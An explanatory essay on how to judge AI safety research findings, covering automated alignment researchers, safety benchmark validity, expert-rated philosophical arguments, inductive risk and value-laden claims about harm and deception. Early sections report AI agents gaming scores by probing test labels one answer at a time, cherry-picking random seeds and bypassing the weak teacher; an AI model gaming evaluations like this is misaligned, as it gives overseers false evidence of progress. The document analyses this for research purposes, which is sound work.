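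The two numbers compare people and agents working under different conditions. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. This team of agents far outperformed this baseline, but the study doesn't show how two people would have done with the same freedom and as many experiments.

The agents also found several ways to game the score, none of which the researchers had predicted. In one, agents changed one test answer at a time and checked whether their PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of. In another, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. These tricks undermine internal validity, because the score goes up even if the training method is no better.

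Other tricks produced correct answers. On a mathematics dataset, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Wen and colleagues found that such shortcuts could even succeed on test problems of a different kind from the training problems. So the scores were accurate and might hold up on new data. But PGR should measure how well a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, and here the teacher contributed nothing, so the scores lacked construct validity.

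Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the researchers disqualified entries in which they detected gaming. They had used the chat data for the main result because it was harder to game. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed gaming only when the cap was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Wen and colleagues then tried the agents' methods on other tasks. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the coding results. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but their technical report identifies it as one that had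 scored 0.78, well below the top score.

The method that failed in production uses the strong model's own preferences between replies to correct the teacher's labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token. The failure therefore has limited external validity too, because a better way of asking, or another of the agents' methods, might have worked.

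The PGR of 0.97 can therefore be correct for two small models and one dataset even if these methods would do little to help people supervise more capable systems. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are not this neat. The small model that stands in for a human supervisor may also make different mistakes from a human. And computing a PGR requires the correct labels, which people will lack when they supervise systems that know more than they do.

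### Testing the winner on something new

Agents that try many methods can inflate the reported score without gaming anything. If they test 150 equally good methods, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about five points too high on average. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) acknowledges this bias in Anthropic's later study of ten alignment failures, where the reported score for each failure was the best of roughly 150. Testing the top-scoring method on data not used to choose it corrects the bias.

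The researchers designed that study to make both gaming and lucky wins less likely. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. Each agent also had to describe its method briefly before seeing any results, so that it could not make up a rationale afterwards, and a second AI model compared the description with the code. For each type of failure, such as deception or flattery, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks (standard tests that give a model a score), and another benchmark was hidden from them. The researchers still detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

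The scoring rule gave the agents a reason to improve on every benchmark. A method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on each one. If a method achieves 90% on one benchmark and nothing on another, the ordinary average is 45%, but the geometric mean is zero. Rewarding improvement on every benchmark helps with construct validity, because a trick that works on one test of deception is less likely to work on four. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not generalize.

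With several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so it could no longer serve as a fresh test of those methods. They then tested the methods with Petri, which simulates longer conversations designed to bring out bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements mostly held up. In an early trial closer to production, an AI researcher trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's alignment scores, though only on the same ten failures. These results are much better evidence of external validity than the April study had.

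The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven failures on which the 28 human researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents could keep improving theirs.

### What a safety benchmark measures

Studies like these depend on what the benchmarks measure. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes many of the scores as proxies for proxies. A researcher writes prompts to represent dangerous situations, then reduces the model's replies to a number, such as the share of prompts it refuses. That number may be a poor measure of how the model would behave in those situations, which may themselves be a poor guide to safety.

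In 68% of the benchmarks, the model gives one reply to one message. People often use AI systems over long conversations, so a model may pass such a test and still give in after an hour of persuasion. Only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. 79% rely mainly on pass rates, which count a mildly rude answer and a usable weapon design as one failure each.

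These figures do not show that most benchmarks fail to measure what they are named after. A jailbreak test that uses a fixed list of known tricks may measure resistance to those tricks well. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only known risks like these. This is a problem mainly when someone takes a good score as evidence that the model is safe in general. A benchmark may also have a good definition without justifying it.

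A score also may not change at the same rate as the harm it represents. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users. The model might stop swearing but still encourage people to hurt themselves. Once someone has defined the harm, how the score relates to it is a factual question that researchers could study by comparing scores with what happens to users. Few benchmark developers have tried anything similar, though MEDFAIR links its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

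In the invented paper, the test set stands in for deception, and the 94% is the probe's result on that test set. Measuring the 94% more precisely would not make the test set represent deception any better. Some definitions of deception include misleading a user over twenty messages without stating anything false. If every false answer in the test set is one sentence long, the paper provides no evidence about how the probe would do on a model that deceives in this way.

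### Rating an argument when nobody can check its conclusion

Nobody can yet test statement 4, that the probe would work on much more capable models, so the authors might argue for it:

1. A model that knowingly gives a false answer represents the truth somewhere in its activations.
2. A probe can find anything that a model represents in its activations.
3. So whenever a model knowingly gives a false answer, a probe can find the truth in its activations.

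A critic might reply that a much more capable model could represent the truth in a form too complicated for a small classifier to read.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected expert ratings of critiques like this one in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025). Their dataset, LMCA, covers topics such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics, where people have neither the right answer nor an accepted method for finding it. It now contains 560 texts that defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

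Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions. Four of them matter most here:

- **Centrality** is how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the critique refutes those claims. A strength of 0.7 means that someone who had fully believed them should now give them a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.3.
- **Correctness** is the share of the critique that is true, including the parts that add nothing to its force.
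- **Clarity** is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.

Raters also judge how much of the critique is irrelevant and whether it sticks to one issue, and then give it an overall score.

In the rubric's example of centrality, the position is that Z follows from either X or Y, which are independent and each 50% likely, so Z is 75% likely. If a critic refutes X, the probability of Z falls by a third, to 50%. A critique of X alone therefore has a centrality of about 1/3, whether or not it succeeds.

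One example in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise is already moral, since calling all her beliefs true endorses whatever she believes people ought to do. All three raters gave it a strength of 1. Claude Opus 4 wrongly accepted the first critique, giving it an overall score of 0.9.

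### How far the raters agreed

Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and other researchers independently rated some of them. Each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes when the text and critique were short. The raters could not see where a critique came from or what others had said about it, though they could often tell when a language model had written it. When two ratings were far apart, the raters discussed them, and anyone who had overlooked something could add a revised rating.

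For a more careful test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the dimensions, the raters' average distance from the final average rating fell from between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion to between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. The final average includes each rater's own final ratings, which pulls it toward them, but almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less.

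Cooper and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each dimension. They think separate figures would mean little for centrality and strength, because raters can divide the same judgment between the two in different ways. Suppose a critic proves that a voting system lacks a property that hardly matters. One rater may decide that the critique makes a minor point successfully (low centrality, high strength), and another that it tries to make a major point and fails (high centrality, low strength). The product of centrality and strength is low for both raters, so Cooper and colleagues compare the products instead.

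Large disagreements about correctness were usually easy to resolve, because they often arose when someone eyeballed how much of a critique was true and got it wrong. Disagreements about strength were harder to resolve. The paper gives the ratings for two critiques that the raters continued to disagree about. One disputes the view that poverty does not limit freedom, arguing that a person born without legs is no freer to walk than one whose legs the government removed at birth. The other opposes ethnic quotas for neighborhoods on the grounds that people have a right to choose where they live.

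| Dimension | Poverty and freedom: four raters | Neighborhood quotas: same four raters |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.83 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.45, 0.20 |
| Correctness | 0.34, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.87, 0.75, 0.75, 0.85 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.86 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.97 |

These are two of the hardest cases, so they are weak evidence of how much raters usually agree. But they show that raters can agree completely on what a critique attacks, and almost completely on what it means, without agreeing on whether it succeeds.

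Raters most often continued to disagree because they read a critique differently, especially if it was vague but resembled a good objection they already knew. They also differed on how much background to assume. For example, one text claims that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally like deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that view plausible at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it, and the raters did not always agree on how much those objections should count. In the middle of the scale, between about 0.2 and 0.8, raters sometimes found no concrete reason for a small difference.

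### Are arguments easier to judge than conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues built the dataset on the idea that people can judge a philosophical argument more easily and less subjectively than its conclusion. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Their own test gives some direct support, since in one case raters largely agreed on a critique's strength although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

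The idea is most convincing for validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The argument about Aunt Dahlia and the argument for the probe are both valid, and anyone who denies this is mistaken. Someone could even write such an argument in Lean, although people would still have to judge whether the Lean version captured what the words meant.

A critique's strength also depends on how plausible the rater finds its premises. Suppose a critique of some claim P argues that A is true, and that if A is true then P is false. A rater who fully accepts the second premise and has credence *a* in A can have a credence of at most 1 − *a* in P. If two raters both accept that premise, but one is 90% sure of A and the other is 30% sure, the first can be at most 10% sure of P and the second at most 70%. They may give the critique strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 without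 either making an error of logic.

If A is a factual claim, one of these raters is closer to the truth, even if nobody can tell which yet. (Philosophers disagree about whether the raters' shared evidence supports exactly one credence.) If A is a value judgment, such as the claim that planners should not override people's choice of where to live, the raters disagree in the same way Ruth and Peter did about importance. Under the rubric, raters should judge appeals to intuition by combining their own sense of what is intuitive with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive. A survey could check the guess, but not whether the rater's own intuition is right.

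Some of the agreement about strength may come from shared premises. Four of the six raters also wrote the paper, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have given different results. They found that differences in bottom-line views caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation, but the opposite might be true in a group with more varied views. A direct test of their idea would also ask the same people how confident they are in each conclusion, then compare their disagreement about the conclusions with their disagreement about strength.

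Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model can gain points by sharing the experts' intuitions as well as by reasoning well. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even ideal ratings would score only about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. But if raters sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong, not all of the gap between 85 and 100 is noise.

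LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, and the last 20% from a test of whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent. A model that rates "A and B" as more likely than A has made a mistake whether or not A is true, so a computer can check consistency without expert opinion. However, a model's beliefs can be consistent and still false. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score on the whole index is about 91. The top model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

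Models can also learn to rate more like the experts. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the LMCA ratings. Before training, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of equally poor critiques by people. This suggests that fluent writing raised its scores even when the reasoning was poor, although the dataset also favors model-written critiques that mislead AI judges. After training, it gave none of these critiques such a high score. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorized their wording, but it may still rely on another superficial feature that rewording doesn't change.

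If Ruth and Peter used the rubric on the critique of the invented paper, both might give it a centrality of 1, because the argument for statement 4 fails if a probe cannot find everything a model represents. They might also agree that the critique is clear and says nothing false, since it claims only that a more capable model could represent the truth in a form too complicated for a small classifier. Ruth could still give it a strength of 0.3 and Peter 0.8, because he thinks such representations are much more likely than Ruth does. They would then disagree about what future models will be like, and experiments on those models may eventually show who was closer.

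## Where values enter a factual finding

Values can affect how much evidence a reviewer demands before accepting a claim, so two reviewers can agree on how likely it is that a safety method works and still disagree about whether to accept that it works. Values can also be part of what a claim means. Reviewers who agree about everything the method does can still disagree about whether it makes a model less harmful.

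### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, including the harm each error would do.

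Suppose a company wants to know whether the probe in the invented paper will catch at least 95% of the lies told by a model it is about to release. Ruth and Peter have read the same evidence, and both think there is a 90% chance that it will. If they accept the claim and it is false, the company gets a false assurance and lies slip through. If they reject the claim and it is true, the company leaves a working lie detector unused. Let A be the cost of the false assurance, R the cost of the wrong rejection, and p the probability that the claim is true. Then:

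Expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × A

Expected cost of rejecting = p × R

Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)A < pR. Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + R), so a reviewer should accept the claim when

p > A / (A + R)

Peter thinks a false assurance would be four times as bad as a wrong rejection. Ruth, who worries most about a future catastrophe, thinks it would be 19 times as bad.

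| | Peter | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A, if R = 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Expected cost of accepting at p = 90% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Expected cost of rejecting at p = 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Threshold A / (A + R) | 80% | 95% |
| Accepts the claim? | Yes | No |

Whether a reviewer should accept a finding depends only on how confident they are in it and how bad a false assurance would be relative to a wrong rejection. At 90% confidence, they should accept it if a false assurance would be less than nine times as bad as a wrong rejection.

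Ruth and Peter agree about the probe, but one of them may have a false belief about the consequences of an error. For example, Ruth may think that the company has no other safeguard when it has five. If they agree on what would follow from each error but still weigh the outcomes differently, they disagree in attitude. Their attitudes don't affect whether the probe will catch 95% of the lies. Everyone in this debate accepts that wanting a hypothesis to be true is no evidence for it.

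More evidence can end the dispute even if the reviewers' values still differ. If an independent team repeats the experiment and both reviewers become 97% confident in the finding, both will accept it. Such checks seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim.

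Navaie also proposes that people should require more evidence for a safety claim when a failure would be more severe and irreversible. The formula is consistent with this, because the threshold rises with A. But the threshold falls as R rises, and wrongly rejecting a safety method can do harm too. If the company is going to release the model whatever the reviewers say, and has no other lie detector, Ruth may decide that a false assurance is only five times as bad as going without a probe that works. Her threshold would then be 83%, and she would accept the claim on the same evidence.

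### Leaving the decision to others

Reviewers could avoid the problem by reporting the probability and letting other people decide what to do with it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought that scientists should do this because a single decision to accept a hypothesis cannot suit everyone who might rely on it. On the same evidence, a batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. Similarly, one company may want the probe as its only defense against lies, and another as one of six defenses. If Ruth and Peter both report 90%, their reviews agree and each company can apply its own threshold.

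Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. Rudner's objection seems hasty, because a scientist can be 90% confident in a claim without also accepting a second claim about her confidence. But she does have to stop checking at some point and write down a number, and how long she should keep checking depends on what is at stake.

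Douglas gives a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists make choices that could be wrong long before they have a probability to report, and that the people who receive the probability cannot weigh risks they never hear about. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists later re-examined the rat liver slides twice, and the tumor counts changed each time. In 1990, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some abnormalities, so they took a majority vote. Because regulators relied on this study, calling every borderline slide healthy risked harm to the public by making dioxin look safer, while calling every one cancerous risked needless costs to industry by making it look more dangerous.

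Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, because they would then tend to make the same errors for treated and untreated rats. It could not fully work here, because the livers of rats given the two higher doses showed signs of poisoning that revealed the dose. Most of the borderline slides also came from those rats.

A lie detector's measured accuracy can depend on how people label unclear cases. Suppose a probe is tested on 1,000 answers, and in 100 of them it is unclear whether the model was lying or confused. The probe classifies all 100 as honest, and it is right about 840 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 94% if the labelers count the unclear answers as honest, and 84% if they count them as lies. A reader who sees only the 94% and bases a probability on it has adopted the labelers' policy without knowing it.

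Placing the probe's line also involves a trade-off between errors. With the line halfway between the theorem's two clouds of activations, the probe misses about 6% of lies and wrongly flags about 6% of honest answers. Moving the line half a standard deviation toward the honest cloud reduces the missed lies to 2% but raises the false alarms to 15%. On a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, accuracy falls from 94% to about 92%. Someone who fears missed lies much more than false alarms should still prefer the moved line.

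The researchers in both examples could report more, giving the accuracy under both labeling policies and stating missed lies and false alarms separately. Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can systematically avoid value-laden decisions in this way, by making uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an organization that does so. MacGillivray (2019) similarly wants value judgments made in a structured analysis of the decision, not in the risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can resolve.

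Betz's strategy works for any choice that researchers notice and have room to report. They cannot report every choice, and deciding which ones to mention requires some view of which errors matter. So they probably cannot keep values out of research altogether. But it is still a fact that the probe scores 94% under one labeling policy and 84% under the other.

Reviewers often can't follow Jeffrey's advice, because conferences ask them to recommend acceptance or rejection. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results. If Ruth and Peter can only vote yes or no on whether the probe is good enough, the editor will see that they disagree and may assume that they read the evidence differently.

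Inductive risk matters less for some claims than for others. Douglas says that scientists gain little by considering the consequences of an error when an error is virtually impossible or would affect nobody outside the field. If several independent checkers have accepted a Lean proof of the probe theorem, Ruth and Peter will both be far more confident than their thresholds require in statement 1, that the theorem follows from its assumptions.

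### When the claim contains a value judgment

If Ruth and Peter were certain of all the evidence, there would be no inductive risk, but they could still disagree about a finding with a term that depended on a value judgment. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls such findings mixed claims. She defines a mixed claim as an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment.

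One of her examples is the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being by how pleasant people's feelings are, by how satisfied they say they are with their lives, or by how well they function. To choose between these measures, psychologists need a view about what makes a life go well, and their choice limits what they can find. If they measure only feelings, they can't find that a tortured artist's life is going well.

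Leonard Dung applies this idea to AI. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, argues that empirical alignment research is "strongly value-laden", meaning that values influence it more than they influence most sciences. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A field is strongly value-laden if mixed claims are central to it, its results are very uncertain, and they bear directly on decisions that affect society.
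2. Calling a system aligned, safe or harmless presupposes a judgment about which behavior is desirable.
3. Empirical alignment research is largely about what makes systems aligned, safe or harmless, so mixed claims are central to it.
4. Its results are very uncertain, because the field is young and researchers have not agreed on its methods and basic concepts.
5. Its results bear directly on decisions that affect society, because they influence which systems companies release and may influence how governments regulate them.
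6. So empirical alignment research is strongly value-laden.

Premises 4 and 5 are hard to dispute for research on deployed chatbots. Dung accepts that they may be false for other work, such as attempts to understand the internals of very simple models.

Premise 2 is weaker for "aligned" than for "helpful" and "harmless". Dung defines technical alignment as building systems that try to do what their designers want. If a fraudster builds a model to write convincing scam emails and it tries to do that, it is technically aligned, and people can establish this without approving of fraud. The premise is much more convincing for "harmless", because nobody can apply that word without deciding what counts as harm. Since researchers often test whether a chatbot is aligned by checking whether it is helpful and harmless, many claims about alignment in practice mix facts with value judgments.

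Dung's main example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In this kind of training, people compare a chatbot's replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Bai and colleagues left crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They acknowledged that deciding how an AI should behave would ultimately benefit from ethical, legal and cultural expertise, but thought the crowdworkers' judgments were enough for exploring "technical alignment". Dung objects that they then discuss their results without taking this assumption into account.

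A different assumption could change those results. Dung suggests that users may underrate the helpfulness of long, nuanced answers, because these are rewarding but take time and concentration to read. If so, models that learn from ratings may be harder to make helpful than the ratings indicate.

Two reviewers can agree on all of a study's numbers and still disagree about whether its method made a chatbot less harmful, because they disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose crowdworkers mark 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies as harmful before a new kind of training and 50 afterwards. The training seems to have cut harm by 75%. But the trained chatbot also refuses 180 medical questions that it used to answer well, and the crowdworkers marked these refusals as harmless. If withholding medical help from people who need it is a harm, the number of harmful replies rose from 200 to 230, an increase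 of 15%.

### Turning the value judgment into a condition

The researchers could avoid taking sides by stating their value assumption as a condition:

- If a harmful reply is one that crowdworkers mark as harmful, the method reduced harmful replies by 75%.
- If refusing to answer a medical question is also harmful, the method increased them by 15%.

Both statements are true of the example, and reviewers can accept both whatever they think harm is. Dung attributes this reply to Betz and to Uwe Peters, who used it against Alexandrova in *Values in science* (2023). Peters argues that if researchers state their findings this way, values affect only which questions they study, as in every science.

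Alexandrova asks how scientists would choose the condition in an earlier version of the proposal, which she draws from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. They could use whatever the community means by well-being, but its members disagree. They could study every conception of well-being, but there are too many, including the view that it consists in knowing God. They could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but decisions about values come up throughout a study, and scientists have often learned things that help them decide well. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

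These are good reasons to think that scientists need to make value judgments and shouldn't hand them all to others, but they don't show that a conditional finding isn't factual. A researcher who picks the crowdworkers' definition because she thinks it is the best available has made a value judgment, but whether harmful replies fell by 75% on that definition doesn't depend on whether she was right to pick it. Alexandrova herself says that a mixed claim can be impartial if values play no further part in whether scientists accept it once they have made the value decisions about measures, methods and standards of evidence.

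Dung instead answers that alignment researchers rarely state such conditions. The abstracts of the empirical studies Dung discusses don't describe any of their assumptions as ethical or normative, or present their conclusions as dependent on one. Dung thinks researchers who report that crowdworkers rated the replies should also identify this as an ethical assumption, make their results explicitly conditional on it, and point out that reasonable people might assume something else.

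More recent evidence supports the claim about practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not say whose values the AI should follow. These figures are approximate, since pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. One exception, which Smart and colleagues quote, is a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It states that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, which is close to the kind of condition Dung asks for.

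But if researchers rarely state the condition, that is a fault in their writing and doesn't show that they couldn't state it. Dung accepts that Peters's argument may succeed in principle, and recommends conditional statements for value assumptions that are important and hard to settle. There may also be too many assumptions to state, which would be an objection to the principle itself. A study with ten value-laden choices, each with two options, has 1,024 possible combinations, too many to report in a paper. But researchers only have to state the combination they used for their finding to be factual. They would need other combinations only to show how much the result depends on their values, and for that they could vary the two or three most controversial choices.

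When a paper says only that a method "reduces harm", each reviewer has to decide what counts as harm. One may take the definition from the methods section, and another may use her own. They will then disagree about whether the finding is correct, and the dispute may be partly about what "harm" means.

Stating the condition, such as whose idea of harm a finding uses, also leaves the value judgment to whoever uses the finding. A company that releases the chatbot because harmful replies fell by 75% is relying on the crowdworkers' idea of harm, even if it hasn't considered it. The finding still carries inductive risk, because someone has to decide whether the evidence for the 75% is strong enough to act on.

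### Is "deception" a value term?

Statement 3 is that the probe detects deception. Whether this is a mixed claim depends on how deception is defined. Suppose a user asks a model to play poker, the model says its hand is strong when it knows the hand is weak, and the probe flags the answer.

If deception means stating something that the default assistant believes to be false, the probe's result is correct. People can apply this definition without making a value judgment, even if researchers chose it for value-based reasons. Under this definition, whether statement 3 is true is a question of construct validity, which tests like those of von Klinski and colleagues can help answer.

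If deception means stating a falsehood to someone who is entitled to the truth, the probe has raised a false alarm, because the user agreed to a game in which players bluff. Deciding who is entitled to the truth takes a value judgment, so this definition makes statement 3 a mixed claim. Ruth and Peter would probably make the same judgment about the poker game, but they might disagree if a grieving user asks whether an earlier visit to the vet would have saved her dog, and the model says no despite believing that it would have. Ruth thinks the user is entitled to the truth, and Peter thinks someone who is plainly asking for comfort is not. If the probe flags this answer, Ruth will count it as a detected lie and Peter as a false alarm, though they agree about what the model believed, what it said and what the probe did.

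## Importance depends on a goal and on facts about threats

Reviewers often call a result important without saying what it is important for, because the context makes the goal clear. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists directions that members of the company's alignment team thought were important. It begins by stating the team's aim, to make future AI systems less likely to cause catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. People who mainly wanted to make chatbots fairer would have listed different directions.

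Once people agree on a goal, they can be right or wrong about what serves it. Anthropic's list includes probes that monitor a model's activations, much like the one in the invented paper. The company considers them promising because activations correspond to the model's reasoning and are hard for the model to control. It also warns that a probe trained on artificial examples may fail on text a model writes by itself. Somebody who doesn't care about preventing catastrophes can still judge whether these claims are true. So if Ruth calls the probe important for preventing catastrophes, she is making a factual claim. If she also means that reviewers should care about it, she is endorsing the goal as well.

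### Splitting a rating into p, q and w

Suppose Ruth and Peter now both use "important" in Ruth's sense, that a result would do a lot of good if it worked as hoped. Their ratings of the probe then depend on three numbers:

- p is the chance that the research succeeds.
- q is the chance that the threat it addresses is real.
- w is the value of averting that threat.

The importance of the research is q × w. Multiplying this by p gives p × q × w, a simple measure of the research's promise. The formula assumes that success would remove the threat completely, that the research is worthless if the threat isn't real, and that p is the same whether or not the threat is real.

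Ruth and Peter agree that p is 0.3, but Ruth puts the value of success at 10 and Peter at 2. Their scores for promise are therefore 3 and 0.6. At least three kinds of disagreement could produce this gap, though it looks like a difference in values.

| What they disagree about | Ruth's q × w | Peter's q × w |
|---|---|---|
| Only how likely the threat is | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Only how much averting it is worth | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
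| Both | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

In the last row, Peter gives the lower rating although he thinks the threat is twice as likely as Ruth does. An editor who sees only the 10 and the 2 can't tell which row is correct. She could find out by asking each how much success would be worth if the threat were certainly real. If both answer 20, they have the same values and disagree about future AI.

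As with statement 4, the forecast about more capable models, there is a correct answer once Ruth and Peter describe the threat precisely enough. If AI systems deceive their developers in the way Ruth fears, her estimate was closer, but this is only weak evidence that she judged better, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. People may not find out whose estimate was closer. If companies adopt the probe and no disaster follows, Ruth can say the probe prevented one, and Peter can say none would have happened anyway.

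*Disagreements about Alignment*, a forum post, points out that approaches to alignment often differ in what they assume about AI systems at least as capable as people across many domains, such as whether all of them would have reason to resist being turned off. Experiments on weaker systems may not settle such questions, because researchers disagree about how much these experiments show about stronger ones. Views range from the belief that a method that works on weaker systems will also work on stronger ones to the belief that its success shows nothing about them. Two reviewers can therefore draw very different estimates from the same experiment of how likely a method is to work on stronger systems.

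The post recommends that researchers try to agree on whether a line of research would contribute meaningfully to alignment if it succeeded, even if they disagree about which line is most promising or most likely to succeed. In the case of the probe, Ruth and Peter could settle whether a working lie detector would help prevent a catastrophe before they argue about whether anyone can build one.

### Same forecast, different values

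Suppose instead that Ruth and Peter agree on every forecast but have to choose between funding the probe and funding a project to stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice. Both projects have the same chance of success. The medical harm is already happening, so its q is 1, and Ruth and Peter both put its w at 5.

The probe is meant to help prevent human extinction. Ruth and Peter agree that extinction would be a loss of 20 points to the people alive at the time. Ruth adds 80 points for the people who would never be born, while Peter adds nothing because he thinks that never existing is not bad for anyone. So w is 100 for Ruth and 20 for Peter.

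Ruth should prefer the probe if 100q is greater than 5, which means that q, the chance of extinction, is above 5%. Peter should prefer it if 20q is greater than 5, which means that q is above 25%. If both think q is 10%, Ruth will choose the probe and Peter will choose the medical project. Further evidence about AI would not show that either had made a mistake about future people, but it could still end their dispute about which project to fund. If it convinced them both that q is 2%, they would both fund the medical project, and at 40% they would both fund the probe.

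The value of averting a threat also depends on facts. Ruth's 80 points depend on how many people she expects to live in the future and how good she expects their lives to be. Someone who worries about digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences, has to consider whether such systems can exist and whether they could suffer. Two people might agree that these systems could suffer but disagree about how much that suffering matters compared with a human's. A difference in w is therefore a difference in values only if the raters agree about what would be lost.

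### When research helps with one threat and worsens another

Ruth and Peter have so far disagreed about how much good a project would do, but raters can also disagree about whether it would do good or harm. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three concepts of alignment and argue that an intervention can promote alignment under one concept and be counterproductive under another. Their main example is research that reduces "hallucination", in which language models state invented things as fact.

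| Concept | What it requires of an AI system | Effect of fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | It does what people want it to do | Helps, because the answers are more accurate |
| Social Judiciousness | Its use doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society | May help, because it spreads less misinformation |
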